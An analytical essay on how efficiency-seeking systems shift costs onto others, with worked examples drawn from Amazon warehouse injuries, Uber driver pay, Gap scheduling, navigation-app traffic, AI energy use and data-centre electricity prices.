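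That study looked at one ranking of each network. In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) simulated 30 rounds of suggestions with five methods. Three methods, including Twitter's, mostly left the minority's share of the top 10% of accounts unchanged. But four of the five, including Twitter's, reduced that share more often than they raised it. The same four made follower counts more unequal. The fifth, Node2Vec, which suggests accounts in similar positions in the network, made follower counts more equal.

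*Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (Fabbri, Croci and colleagues, 2021) started from a real network of 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social media site, and varied the size and homophily of a minority group within it. A minority whose members mostly linked to one another gained more than its share of exposure, while one whose members mostly linked to outsiders lost out. In both the minority and the majority, some recommenders sent most new links to a few "super-stars". A minority's total exposure can therefore rise while most of its members gain little.

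All three studies relied on simulations, so they show what could happen rather than what has happened to any particular group. Skill is not a factor in the simulations, and *Minorities in networks and algorithms* (2022) points out that this kind of inequality can emerge whatever people's abilities.

### Decisions that move upwards

Optimisation can also change who makes decisions. Suppose a city has thirty branch libraries, and each branch librarian chooses the books. One stocks many large-print novels because many of her readers have poor eyesight. Head office can't easily check such reasons, so it leaves the choice to her. Then the city installs software that records every loan, and head office sets all the branches a target for loans per metre of shelf.

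When a library is given a numerical target, the librarian still picks the books, but she has to pick ones that raise the number or justify her choices to people who see only the number. Large-print novels take up a lot of shelf space, so she buys fewer. Whoever chose the target now makes the most important decision, which is what the library is for.

The change can reinforce itself. The software records loans but not the readers who stopped coming, so head office may never learn what harm the target does. When the librarian retires, her successor will have no reason to find out who needs large print, and head office will then be able to say truthfully that nobody at the branch knows better.

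Central measurement can also correct bad local judgement. A librarian who buys only what she likes to read may serve her neighbourhood worse than one who follows a crude target, and without figures this may go unnoticed.

### What hierarchy saves

The economist Luis Garicano set out a general case for hierarchy in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). Solving problems takes knowledge, and learning takes time and effort, so it is wasteful for everyone to learn to solve problems they seldom meet. In his model, workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to specialists.

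Suppose ten employees each face 100 problems a month, of which 80 are common and 20 rare. Learning to solve the common ones takes a week, and the rare ones take ten more. Training all ten employees in everything takes 110 weeks. If they learn only the common problems and an eleventh person learns everything, training takes 21 weeks. That saves 89 weeks, or 3,560 hours at 40 hours a week. The specialist then answers 200 questions a month, which takes 1,200 hours a year at half an hour each. The hierarchy therefore saves money within the first year if the specialist is paid about the same as everyone else.

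When it becomes easier to ask for help, workers should learn less and pass more questions up. A messaging system has this effect by making it easier for the librarian to ask head office. Workers should decide more for themselves when learning becomes easier, as when a good reference tool lets the librarian answer hard questions alone.

Garicano argues convincingly that hierarchy doesn't only serve the people at the top, but his argument is for sending rare problems to someone who knows more about them. A central target governs everyday choices, which the person making them often understands better. The target does save communication, since head office can read one number instead of thirty reports, and that saving may justify some bad choices about books.

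Someone at the centre can also coordinate people who would otherwise get in each other's way. When Paliskara and colleagues had AI agents share limited resources, a single coordinator did better for the group than separate agents in all four settings. But that coordinator's task was to serve every user, while a head office that counts only loans has a narrower objective. The readers who lose their large-print novels had no part in choosing that objective and get nothing in return, so their loss is an external cost.

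## Efficiency at work and the costs borne by workers

A company that sets a target for output per paid hour can leave the people doing the work worse off, just as a head office that sets a library a target for loans can leave readers worse off. Many companies now pursue output targets through algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, time, rate or pay for work, or to discipline workers.

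Suppose a warehouse pays ten people $20 an hour for a ten-hour shift in which they pack 10,000 items. Its labour cost is

$$\frac{\text{hourly pay} \times \text{paid hours}}{\text{items}} = \frac{20 \times 100}{10{,}000} = 0.20,$$

or 20 cents an item. If everyone works 20% faster, the cost falls to 16.7 cents. If people spend ten of the hours waiting for lorries, and software lets the manager stop paying for those hours, it falls to 18 cents. It also falls to 18 cents if software works out who would accept less, and average pay drops to $18.

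Making work more efficient need not harm anyone, as when clearer aisles speed up a warehouse, but it can also shift costs to workers. A faster pace can injure them, matching staffing closely to demand can leave them with unpaid waiting time or unstable hours, and pay that varies by person or by job can make income hard to predict.

### Amazon's Project Soteria

In early 2020, injury rates in Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level. Because of the pandemic, Amazon had just stopped monitoring how fast people worked, paused automatic discipline for slowness and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. Amazon set up a research team, Project Soteria, to explain the drop. The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) made the team's work public. It reports an 18-month investigation by the majority staff of the committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders.

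The team analysed the work of about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks, using 42 variables such as staffing, customer demand and disciplinary write-ups. Injuries were most strongly correlated with the number of orders at a site, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight they lifted. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slowness. The team attributed this to stress and fear of dismissal. In the team's model, every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

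Amazon's researchers called this a causal analysis, but they had no experiment. Several policies changed within weeks of each other during the pandemic. Write-ups also go to the slowest workers, some of whom may be slow because they are already in pain.

The team proposed keeping the pause on speed-related discipline and testing more flexible time off at some sites. Amazon's leaders rejected both ideas and asked for proposals that would reduce injuries without hurting productivity or on-time delivery. In August 2020 the team suggested sending automatic write-ups to the slowest 3% of workers instead of 5%. Amazon did so when it resumed speed-related discipline that October, but later went back to 5%.

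The same August report posed the problem in a new way. Let $r$ be the number of items a worker handles per hour, $x$ the company's policies on matters such as staffing and time off, and $I(r, x)$ the resulting likelihood of injury. The team had begun by asking which policies would make $I$ smaller. It now looked for the solution to

$$\max_{r,\,x} \; r \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(r, x) \le I_{\max}.$$

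Injury has become a constraint, so the company gains nothing by reducing injuries below the limit. If a new policy makes the work safer, the optimal response for the company is to raise the pace until injuries return to the limit.

The team worked this out for pickers, who take items off shelves, in warehouses where robots bring the shelves to them. Its "optimized solution" would have raised the rate from 282 items an hour to 341 without changing the likelihood of injury. Amazon would have had to fill every position, which meant increasing staffing by 26%, and increase unpaid time off by more than 600%. The plan also required far more disciplinary write-ups, which the team had linked to injuries.

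A rate of 341 items an hour with the same number of injuries would mean about 17% fewer injuries per item than at 282. The plan would have used all of that improvement to increase speed. If the rate had stayed at 282, the same extra staff and time off would presumably have made the work safer than before. The Senate staff found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

A small trial in 2021 suggests that warehouses can reduce injuries without a lasting loss of speed. At a warehouse in Washington state, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job. Musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, tendons and joints) fell by 50%. Pickers' average rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. The trial covered one site for about three months, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Amazon has said it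 uses some job rotation, but the Senate staff found no evidence that it made this programme permanent.

### The counter-study

In 2022 the Soteria team proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new robot-carried shelf reached a worker. Amazon's head of workplace health and safety had another internal team, Core AI, reanalyse the data. Core AI reported that people who handled 250 items an hour were injured at slightly more than half the rate of those who handled 100. It disputed that speed caused injuries and suggested that slower workers were intrinsically more likely to get hurt, which it called "frailty". On its advice, Amazon dropped the planned trial of the gaps.

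Core AI acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time. Its data therefore could not show whether injured workers had been slow before they were hurt or had slowed down because of their injuries. One man told the Senate investigators that his rate fell from 212 picks an hour to 55 after he injured his shoulder.

Core AI also had data on how fast people worked but not on how fast managers expected them to work. Suppose that a higher target doubles everyone's yearly risk of injury, from 1% to 2% for the fittest workers and from 4% to 8% for the rest. The fittest will be the fastest and the least injured under either target. A comparison of workers within a site would therefore show that faster workers were injured less often, even though raising the target had doubled the injuries.

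None of this proves Soteria right, since its finding about write-ups has a similar weakness. A trial that introduced the gaps at randomly chosen sites could have settled much of the disagreement.

### Project Elderwand

Around 2021 a separate Amazon project, Elderwand, studied the lower backs of pickers in robotic warehouses. It put the upper limit for a ten-hour shift at 1,940 picking movements, or about 216 an hour excluding breaks. The average picker made 2,398, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000. The researchers proposed that the software which already suggested half-minute breaks should stop assigning work to anyone picking too fast.

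According to the Senate HELP Committee's staff, Elderwand estimated that this limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. That number may be a mistake, because going from 2,398 movements to 1,940 is also a 19.1% reduction. The project also estimated that every 100 extra items raise the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%, which would mean the limit reduces the risk by only about 3% to 4%.

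The researchers designed Amazon's pilot to look for disruption to operations, and it included too few people to measure an effect on injuries. Amazon nevertheless says the pilot showed that the breaks were ineffective. An Amazon witness later testified that the software could not enforce the limit. The pilot is therefore evidence against that software, but it does not show whether fewer picks would prevent injuries.

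### Amazon's reply and the injury records

Amazon called the Senate report selective and outdated, and said it had never used Soteria. It also pointed out that its deliveries had become faster while injuries became rarer. From 2019 to 2023, its American rate of recordable injuries, those needing more than basic first aid, fell by 28%. Amazon attributes its speed to keeping goods closer to customers and says it does not push people harder. This is a good answer to the claim that fast delivery must injure people, but it does not show whether higher targets make pickers more likely to get hurt, because a better delivery network could lower injuries while higher targets raised them.

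The report has a partisan origin and was written to make a case against Amazon. Investigators interviewed 135 workers out of more than 800,000, and all 135 had chosen to come forward. Amazon supplied only 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff, so the investigators had to reconstruct Soteria's first proposals from later reports. The documents are strong evidence of what Amazon's researchers told its leaders, but weaker evidence that the researchers were correct.

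Companies must also report injuries to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, used these records in *Failure to Deliver* (2025) to calculate Amazon's injuries per 100 full-time workers. The rates below are rounded, so they do not add up exactly.

| Result of the injury | 2020 | 2024 |
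|---|---|---|
| Time off work | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Lighter duties | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Other recordable injuries | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| All recordable injuries | 6.6 | 6.0 |

The rate of injuries that kept people off work fell by more than half, which matches Amazon's account, but the rate of injuries that put people on lighter duties rose by about a third. The totals do not show whether people are getting hurt less badly or Amazon is finding lighter work for people it would once have sent home.

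Amazon's measured progress also depends on the starting year. Amazon counts from 2019, before the pandemic measures. The unions count from 2020, which was the last full year before Amazon promised to halve its injury rate, but also the year in which Soteria's researchers recorded historic lows.

Amazon's warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2024, compared with 3.0 at other companies' warehouses. The unions count an injury as serious if it leads to time off or lighter duties, and lighter duties account for the whole gap. Amazon's rate of injuries leading to time off was 1.0, lower than that of other warehouses. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have more than 1,000 employees, where the average injury rate is higher. But Amazon employed 79% of the workers in that group in 2024, so the group's average mostly reflects Amazon's own injury rate.

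Robots may be part of the explanation. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) describes a study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, based partly on records from 2016 to 2019. Amazon's robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than its conventional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries. The researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the increase in non-severe injuries. Robots can take over dangerous lifting but leave people with faster, more repetitive tasks.

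The unions also point to sales events such as Prime Day in July 2024, when serious injuries at Amazon rose from 770 to 1,032 a week. This count doesn't adjust for hours worked, which rise in busy weeks, so some of the increase would have happened even if each hour was as safe as usual. Amazon has since reported further progress, with the recordable injury rate at its American warehouses falling 16% in 2025, but the rate of injuries causing time off did not change that year.

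Amazon has also won the main legal case about its pace of work. Washington state had cited the company for hazardous conditions, but after a long hearing a judge ruled in July 2024 that the state had too little evidence that the pace was dangerous, according to Amazon's account in Claims Journal (2024). The judge had heard testimony about Soteria. The Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reported that a state board upheld the decision that October and that the state planned to appeal to a court. The ruling deserves considerable weight because both sides could question the witnesses, but it does not establish that the pace was safe.

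Other cases had less clear outcomes. In December 2024 the US Department of Labor announced a settlement that requires Amazon to take measures against back and other musculoskeletal injuries at its facilities nationwide. Amazon paid $145,000, and OSHA withdrew nine of its ten citations, according to Engadget's *Amazon to pay OSHA $145,000 in workplace safety settlement*. In November 2026 New York State told unions it was investigating complaints about Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, according to Irizarry Aponte's *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse*. Workers there say Amazon has not given them their quotas in writing, as state law requires. Amazon says it complies with the law and does not use fixed quotas.

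### Waiting and pay at Uber

Uber pays its British drivers for driving to a pick-up and for carrying a passenger, but not for waiting in between. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that time spent logged in and available also counts as work. Since drivers' waiting time costs Uber nothing, it can get cars to passengers faster by having more drivers on the road, which leaves drivers waiting longer without pay.

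*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, who had used their legal right to request their data from Uber. It compared the year before Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023 with the year after. Before the change, fares depended on time and distance, and Uber kept 25%. Under dynamic pricing, Uber sets the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and factors it does not disclose.

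The table gives average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel and insurance. Dividing the first row by the second gives the approximate share of working time that Uber paid for.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Share of time that was paid | 60% | 53% |

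Hourly pay including waiting time fell by 14%, but hourly pay for time on a job fell by only 3%. If drivers had still been on a job 60% of the time, they would have earned about £21.50 an hour. Most of the loss therefore came from extra waiting. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers.

Press reports had suggested that Uber sometimes took as much as 47% of a fare. Uber replied that its cut is lower than that when averaged over a week and has been stable for many years. Binns and colleagues confirm that the average cut stayed at 25%, although the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber took more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

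Uber can keep more money from fares even if the average percentage it takes per trip stays the same. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another £40. If Uber takes 25% of each fare, it keeps £12.50. If it takes 15% of the small fare and 35% of the large one, the average of the two percentages is still 25%, but it keeps £15.50. Binns and colleagues found this pattern, with Uber taking a larger percentage of more expensive fares. The amount Uber kept per hour of paid driving, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 in 2020–2022 to £11.70 in 2023–2024. Inflation may account for some of that increase.

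Drivers' earnings also diverged. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts beforehand, and neither working hours nor experience explained the difference. Those who did better tended to accept slightly more of the jobs they were offered.

Pay also seemed to become harder to predict. A statistical model based on trips in 2021 explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022, but one based on 2022 predicted 2023 far worse than guessing the average. However, a model based on 2017 explained 79% of the variation in 2023, so the 2022 model's failure may partly reflect changes Uber made to its records that year. A model based on 2023 predicted 2024 well. If pricing remains stable, drivers may be able to relearn which trips are worth taking.

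Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused all these changes. They had no comparison group, and passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time. An influx of new drivers, which some participants complained about, could explain much of the extra waiting. The participants had volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, and were a small part of a workforce of about 100,000. The study is good evidence of what happened to these drivers' pay, but it does not show that Uber paid people less because its software predicted they would accept less.

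### Steadier shifts at Gap

Shops can shift risk in a similar way by changing employees' hours to match expected demand. When a shop cuts hours in a quiet week, its staff lose wages that it would otherwise have paid despite having fewer customers. In a 2016 survey, 80% of American hourly workers said that their weekly hours varied, by an average of 38% of their usual hours. Forty per cent knew their schedules a week or less in advance.

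Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, tested whether shops need such instability to be profitable. The clothing company Gap let them randomly assign 19 of 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago to a new scheduling system, from November 2015 to August 2016. All 28 stores already published schedules two weeks ahead and no longer used on-call shifts, which managers could cancel a few hours before they began. The 19 stores added five more practices:

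- Employees could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager.
- Shifts started and ended at more consistent times.
- Each person worked more similar days and times from week to week.
- A core group of part-time staff received a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week.
- Some stores received extra staff at times when more help seemed likely to raise sales.

Median sales rose by 7% and revenue per hour of labour by 5%, compared with the control stores. Williams and colleagues estimated the extra revenue at $2.9 million over 35 weeks, while the extra staff cost about $31,200. The trial's later journal paper, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, gave a lower estimate for sales. Equitable Growth's summary of the paper, *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity*, reports that sales rose by 3.3% and labour use fell by 1.8%, which together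 raised productivity by 5.1%. The researchers attributed the savings in labour to greater effort and less lateness.

Changes in the number of customers explained only 30% of the week-to-week variation in staffing hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which changed promotions at the last minute, sent inaccurate information about deliveries and arranged visits by executives. Employees put up with unstable hours that did little to help the company.

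The trial is strong evidence that protecting workers can raise output, because the researchers assigned stores at random and measured actual sales. But it covered only 28 stores of one company. It also combined several changes, including extra staff, so it can't isolate the effect of steadier hours. The benefits for workers were modest. Schedules became somewhat more consistent, but most workers did not get more hours.

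Gap's old scheduling system was partly a mistake, because its managers could count the hours they saved but not the sales they lost when tired or inexperienced staff served customers badly. The company was still slow to act on the trial's results. HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reported that Gap had not committed to stable scheduling, and when the trial ended Gap cut the advance notice of schedules from two weeks to ten days. One possible obstacle, mentioned by Williams and colleagues, is that a company-wide change might require new scheduling software.

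### Do wages already pay for the risk?

Employers can reply that people who take risky or unpredictable jobs are paid extra for it. Economists call the extra pay a compensating wage differential. If workers know the risks and can easily change jobs, a company that makes its jobs more dangerous must raise wages to keep its staff. The company then bears the cost of the danger and has a reason to reduce it.

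The required pay rise may be small. Let $\Delta p$ be the extra yearly chance of injury and $L$ the part of the loss that insurance doesn't cover. A worker who cares only about the average loss will want at least

$$\Delta p \times L$$

more a year. The serious injury rates of 5.9 and 3.0 per 100 workers differ by 0.029 per worker. If each injury costs the worker $20,000 (an invented figure), the extra pay should be $580 a year, or 29 cents an hour for someone who works 2,000 hours. Amazon reports average base pay of more than $23 an hour for its full-time operations staff, which could easily include 29 cents for risk. But the wage alone cannot show that it does. That would require knowing what the same people could earn in a safer job.

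Wages can compensate workers for a risk only if they know about it. Amazon's pickers know that the work is tiring, and OSHA publishes injury records for each site. But the public did not learn until 2024 that Amazon's researchers had linked write-ups to a doubled risk of injury and had calculated a limit that the average picker exceeded. If those researchers were right, which Amazon disputes, pickers were bearing an undisclosed risk, and the part that their pay did not cover is an external cost.

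Uber's drivers can see how long they wait, but not what each passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask. Since the end of 2024, Uber has shown them its average cut for the week, but not its cut of each trip. This makes it hard for drivers to judge how much more Uber could afford to pay them.

Workers also need other employers to choose from. Amazon employed 39% of American warehouse workers in 2024, according to the Strategic Organizing Center, and an employer with few rivals can keep wages low without losing many people. But a national share is only a rough guide to this power, because a picker in a large city might be able to switch to a shop or a restaurant, while one in a small town may find no other job nearby.

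Leaving also has costs. Suppose a picker would lose $1,000 in pay by changing jobs, and her employer raises the pace in a way that adds $580 a year to her expected losses. Leaving for an otherwise identical job pays off only if she would have stayed for at least another 21 months. New recruits can demand better terms before they start, but an employer can impose worse terms on people who have already settled in. One Uber driver told Binns and colleagues that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". Yet new drivers kept joining, so for some people the job was still better than the alternatives.

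The Uber data allow a rough test of whether pay compensated for the extra waiting, since pay for time on a job should then have risen as waiting increased. To keep total pay at £22.20 an hour when drivers were on a job only 53% of the time, Uber would have had to pay about £41.80 for each hour on a job. It paid £35.91, less than the year before. Compensation might come later, if enough drivers leave and Uber has to pay more to replace them. Drivers' other options may also have got worse that year, which would have let Uber keep them without paying more.

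## Efficiency and the costs borne by the environment and by neighbours

Pursuing speed and savings can also hurt people who neither work for a company nor buy from it. In the simplest case, traffic, a driver who takes the quickest route may slow down other drivers and disturb the people who live along it.

### Two roads

Pigou used a choice between two roads to show how sensible individual decisions can waste time. In the usual modern version, one road into town always takes an hour. The other takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of drivers use it, so it takes half an hour with half the drivers and an hour with all of them. The second road is never slower than the first, so an app that finds each driver the quickest route will send everyone down it, and every journey will take an hour.

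A planner who wanted the lowest average time would minimise

$$x \cdot x + (1-x) \cdot 1.$$

The best value is $x = 1/2$. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and half take 60, for an average of 45. No one is slower than before, but the split will not last if drivers can choose, because anyone on the first road could save half an hour by switching. Each driver who switches slightly delays everyone already on the second road. This delay is an external cost that the app's objective omits.

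The planner's objective also omits harm to people who live near the roads. Suppose the second road runs past houses, and its noise and fumes harm the residents by the equivalent of $x/2$ hours per driver in town. Adding this harm to the sum changes the best value to $x = 1/4$. Reducing the harm to residents therefore lengthens the average journey by about four minutes, to about 49 minutes.

### Navigation apps in real cities

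*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated the morning rush hour in three Italian cities, using GPS records of private cars and routes recommended by services such as Google Maps and TomTom. The share of drivers following an app ranged from 0% to 100% across the simulations. The other drivers took the fastest route, with some random errors.

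| | Florence | Milan | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the number of road segments used, from no app users to all | 12–14% | 4–7% | 10–14% |
| Share of CO₂ emitted on main roads, no app users | 18% | 10% | 26% |
| Share of CO₂ emitted on main roads, all drivers using apps | 36% | 26% | 34% |

In heavy traffic, emissions fell when some drivers used a navigation app, but for most services the benefit shrank or vanished once more than about 60% to 80% of drivers used one. When every driver in Milan used Google Maps or one of TomTom's services, emissions were 19% to 22% lower than with no apps. But in Rome, where the apps sent cars to main roads that were already busy, four of the six services eventually raised emissions, with Bing Maps raising them by 9%.

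TomTom's eco-routing, one of the six, weighs fuel against time. It followed much the same pattern as the others, though it was not among the four that raised emissions in Rome. Changing the objective from time to fuel may achieve little if the app still doesn't count the fuel that other drivers burn in the resulting queue.

These simulations count against the idea that apps generally push traffic off main roads and into quiet streets. The extra traffic can still badly affect some streets. An extra 200 cars an hour would hardly matter on a road that carries 3,000, but would transform one that carries 20. Overdorf and colleagues cite a 2018 Los Angeles Times report of spinouts and crashes on one of the city's steepest streets after apps began sending drivers there. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) adds that local authorities and residents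 may have to pay for repairs to roads not built for the traffic, sometimes so that long-distance drivers can save a negligible amount of time. Both sources describe particular places without counting cars before and after, so they cannot show how common the problem is. The simulations also suggest that apps expose people who live beside main roads to more fumes.

### Delivery vans and shopping trips

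A delivery van can replace many car journeys. Suppose a shopper makes an 8 km round trip to a shop in a car that emits 170 g of CO₂ per km, for a total of 1,360 g. A van that emits 300 g per km and delivers 100 parcels on a 60 km round emits only 180 g per parcel. But if the company promises delivery within two hours, the van may have to leave with only four parcels. On a 20 km round, it then emits 1,500 g per parcel, more than the car, and would need to carry at least five parcels to emit less.

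These figures are illustrative and assume the shopper would otherwise make a special trip by car. Someone who walks to the shop, or stops there on the way home from work, saves little or nothing by ordering online.

In this example, fast delivery does damage because it leaves less time to fill the van. A company that stores goods closer to its customers, as Amazon says it does, may be able to deliver quickly and still fill its vans. But Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, point out that online shopping has led to smaller shops and bigger warehouses, which redistributes the environmental impact of buildings and transport. Total emissions can therefore fall while more lorries pass the houses near a warehouse.

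### When efficiency raises total use

Cheap, convenient delivery may also lead people to order more. This is an example of the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency increases use and so cancels some or all of the saving. When the increase is large enough to raise total consumption, economists call it the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that using coal more economically would increase the amount burned. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes him as calling it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect the opposite.

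Whether total use rises depends on the elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, which is roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. Let $e$ be the energy needed for one task, and suppose first that energy is the only cost, so that the price is proportional to $e$. The number of tasks is then proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon}$, and total energy use to

$$e \times e^{-\varepsilon} = e^{1-\varepsilon}.$$

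If $\varepsilon$ is above 1, a fall in $e$ raises the total. The table shows what happens when the energy per task halves.

| Elasticity | Number of tasks | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% |
| 1 | doubles | unchanged |
| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% |

Energy is usually only part of a task's price, which weakens the rebound. If it makes up a tenth, halving the energy per task lowers the price by 5%. Even with a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, the number of tasks then rises by 8% and total energy use falls by 46%.

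Efficiency cuts total energy use when people already have about as much of something as they want, or when energy is a small part of what they pay for it. A household with a more efficient dishwasher is unlikely to wash many more dishes. Computing was once similar. For much of the past two decades, better hardware and cooling offset much of the growth in data centres' workload, as Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that dot-com-era forecasts of soaring energy use proved wrong.

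### The energy used by AI

Answering a short question with AI takes very little electricity. In 2025 Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini model at 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34, the latter about as much as a 10-watt bulb uses in two minutes. Google also reported that its figure had fallen 33-fold in a year. The International Energy Agency, which collects these disclosures in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), calculates that even at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour each, 10 billion queries a day would use about 3.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, compared with the 485 TWh used by all data centres in 2025.

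Data centres' total electricity use is nevertheless growing fast. It rose by 17% in 2025, and by 50% at centres focused on AI. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity.

This is partly because people now give AI much bigger jobs. The IEA estimates that a mid-sized model uses about 0.05 watt-hours to generate a piece of text, counting only its main processors. The same model may use about 50 watt-hours when it reasons at length and works through a task in several steps. Even with a tenfold improvement in efficiency, switching from the first kind of job to the second would increase energy use per job a hundredfold.

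The IEA says that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, so if that fall applied to everything they did, they would have done at least 15 times as much work as the year before. Major AI companies reported three times as many active users over roughly the same period, so the average user would account for five times as much work. The calculation is rough because some of the electricity goes to training new models rather than serving users.

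Such growth is consistent with a strong rebound but does not prove one, because the models also improved, and people might have used them more even at the old price. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds an elasticity above 1 when the price of AI halves, but in a simulated market. The review *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) concludes that research on such systemic effects is limited and mostly conceptual.

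The size of the rebound probably depends heavily on the type of efficiency improvement. Computing equipment accounts for most of a data centre's costs, and electricity is usually a small share. A chip that does the same work with less power should therefore cause little rebound through lower prices. Software that halves the computation a task needs also halves the number of chips it needs, which allows a much larger price cut and rebound.

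Luccioni and colleagues argue that counting the electricity used by data centres misses other kinds of rebound. New AI features can push people to replace their phones early, and AI-targeted advertising encourages them to buy more of everything. Other indirect effects reduce energy use. The IEA estimates that existing AI applications in transport, industry and buildings could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of global final energy consumption. That would be several times what data centres are likely to use in 2030, but the estimate assumes that companies overcome many obstacles to using AI this way.

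### Electricity bills near data centres

A new data centre can lower or raise its neighbours' electricity prices. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year for its power stations and cables, sells 1,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, and spends another 5 cents on each kilowatt-hour (kWh). It has to charge 15 cents per kWh to cover its costs. A data centre that buys an additional 250 GWh a year spreads the fixed costs over more units and brings the price down to 13 cents. But if serving it requires new equipment costing $50 million a year, and all customers share that cost, the price rises to 17 cents.

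The best evidence about the past supports the first outcome. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that the growth of data centres between 2019 and 2024 left the average American household's rates about 6% lower than they would otherwise have been. The paper uses the length of highway planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centres would go, because companies may build where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make a simple comparison of states misleading. This method works only if, among states with similar populations and economies, the highway plan affects household electricity prices only through data centres. That is a strong assumption, since highways also attract factories and warehouses.

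The technology industry has welcomed the result. NetChoice, a trade group, stresses that the states adding the most data centres have not had the steepest bills. It also points to the study's finding that large customers do not seem to be shifting costs onto households.

State averages can hide local increases in electricity rates. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a report by the consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found rates rose slightly on average after a county got its first data centre. Larger effects have appeared in PJM, the regional electricity market that includes Virginia's cluster of data centres. Power station operators there receive payments for promising to be available, and E3 attributes about half of the jump in those payments between two recent auctions to growth in demand, mainly from data centres.

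The estimate by Watten and colleagues may also be a poor guide to the future. *AI for AI* (2026) objects that it covers a period when demand grew slowly and the grid had spare capacity. Watten and colleagues themselves warn that supply shortages could reverse the effect.

Zhou and colleagues modelled how household electricity costs in Texas would change if companies built all 371 data-centre projects they have announced there, which would draw 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. Costs would rise by 1.64 cents per kWh between May and October, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh. The estimate ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the year's weather. About two-thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and one-third from charges for new transmission lines.

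Many announced projects will never be built, but the increase does not shrink in proportion. With only a quarter of the planned demand, the wholesale part of the increase was still 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for all of the demand. Traders, however, seemed to expect supply to keep up. In March 2026, the IEA found little sustained rise up to 2030 in the price of north Texas electricity futures.

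Most of this increase is not an external cost in the strict sense, because it reaches households through the price of electricity, and generators gain much of what households lose. The transmission charge is a clearer case of cost shifting, since households would help pay for lines that the data centres made necessary. In March 2026 seven large technology companies signed a voluntary White House pledge to limit the effect of their data centres on other people's bills, for example by paying for grid upgrades.

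### Air and water

In the Texas model, allowing new gas plants beside the data centres cuts the increase in household costs across the state from 1.64 to 0.92 cents, because less power has to travel through crowded lines. But the model then puts gas plants at 44 of the 51 places where data centres connect to the grid, and people living nearby would breathe the exhaust. The model does not include that harm, which is an external cost on any definition.

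Companies are already planning to power data centres with on-site gas plants. The IEA thinks these plants may have 15 to 27 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the current opposition to data centres back to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution and lack of public oversight at a site run by Elon Musk's company xAI.

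Data centres also use water to carry away heat, and much of the water evaporates. Microsoft's water consumption rose by 34% in 2022, to 1.7 billion gallons, according to Luccioni and colleagues, and Google's rose by about 20%. Company totals are a poor measure of the effect on any one town, which depends on how much water a site takes and how much the area can spare.

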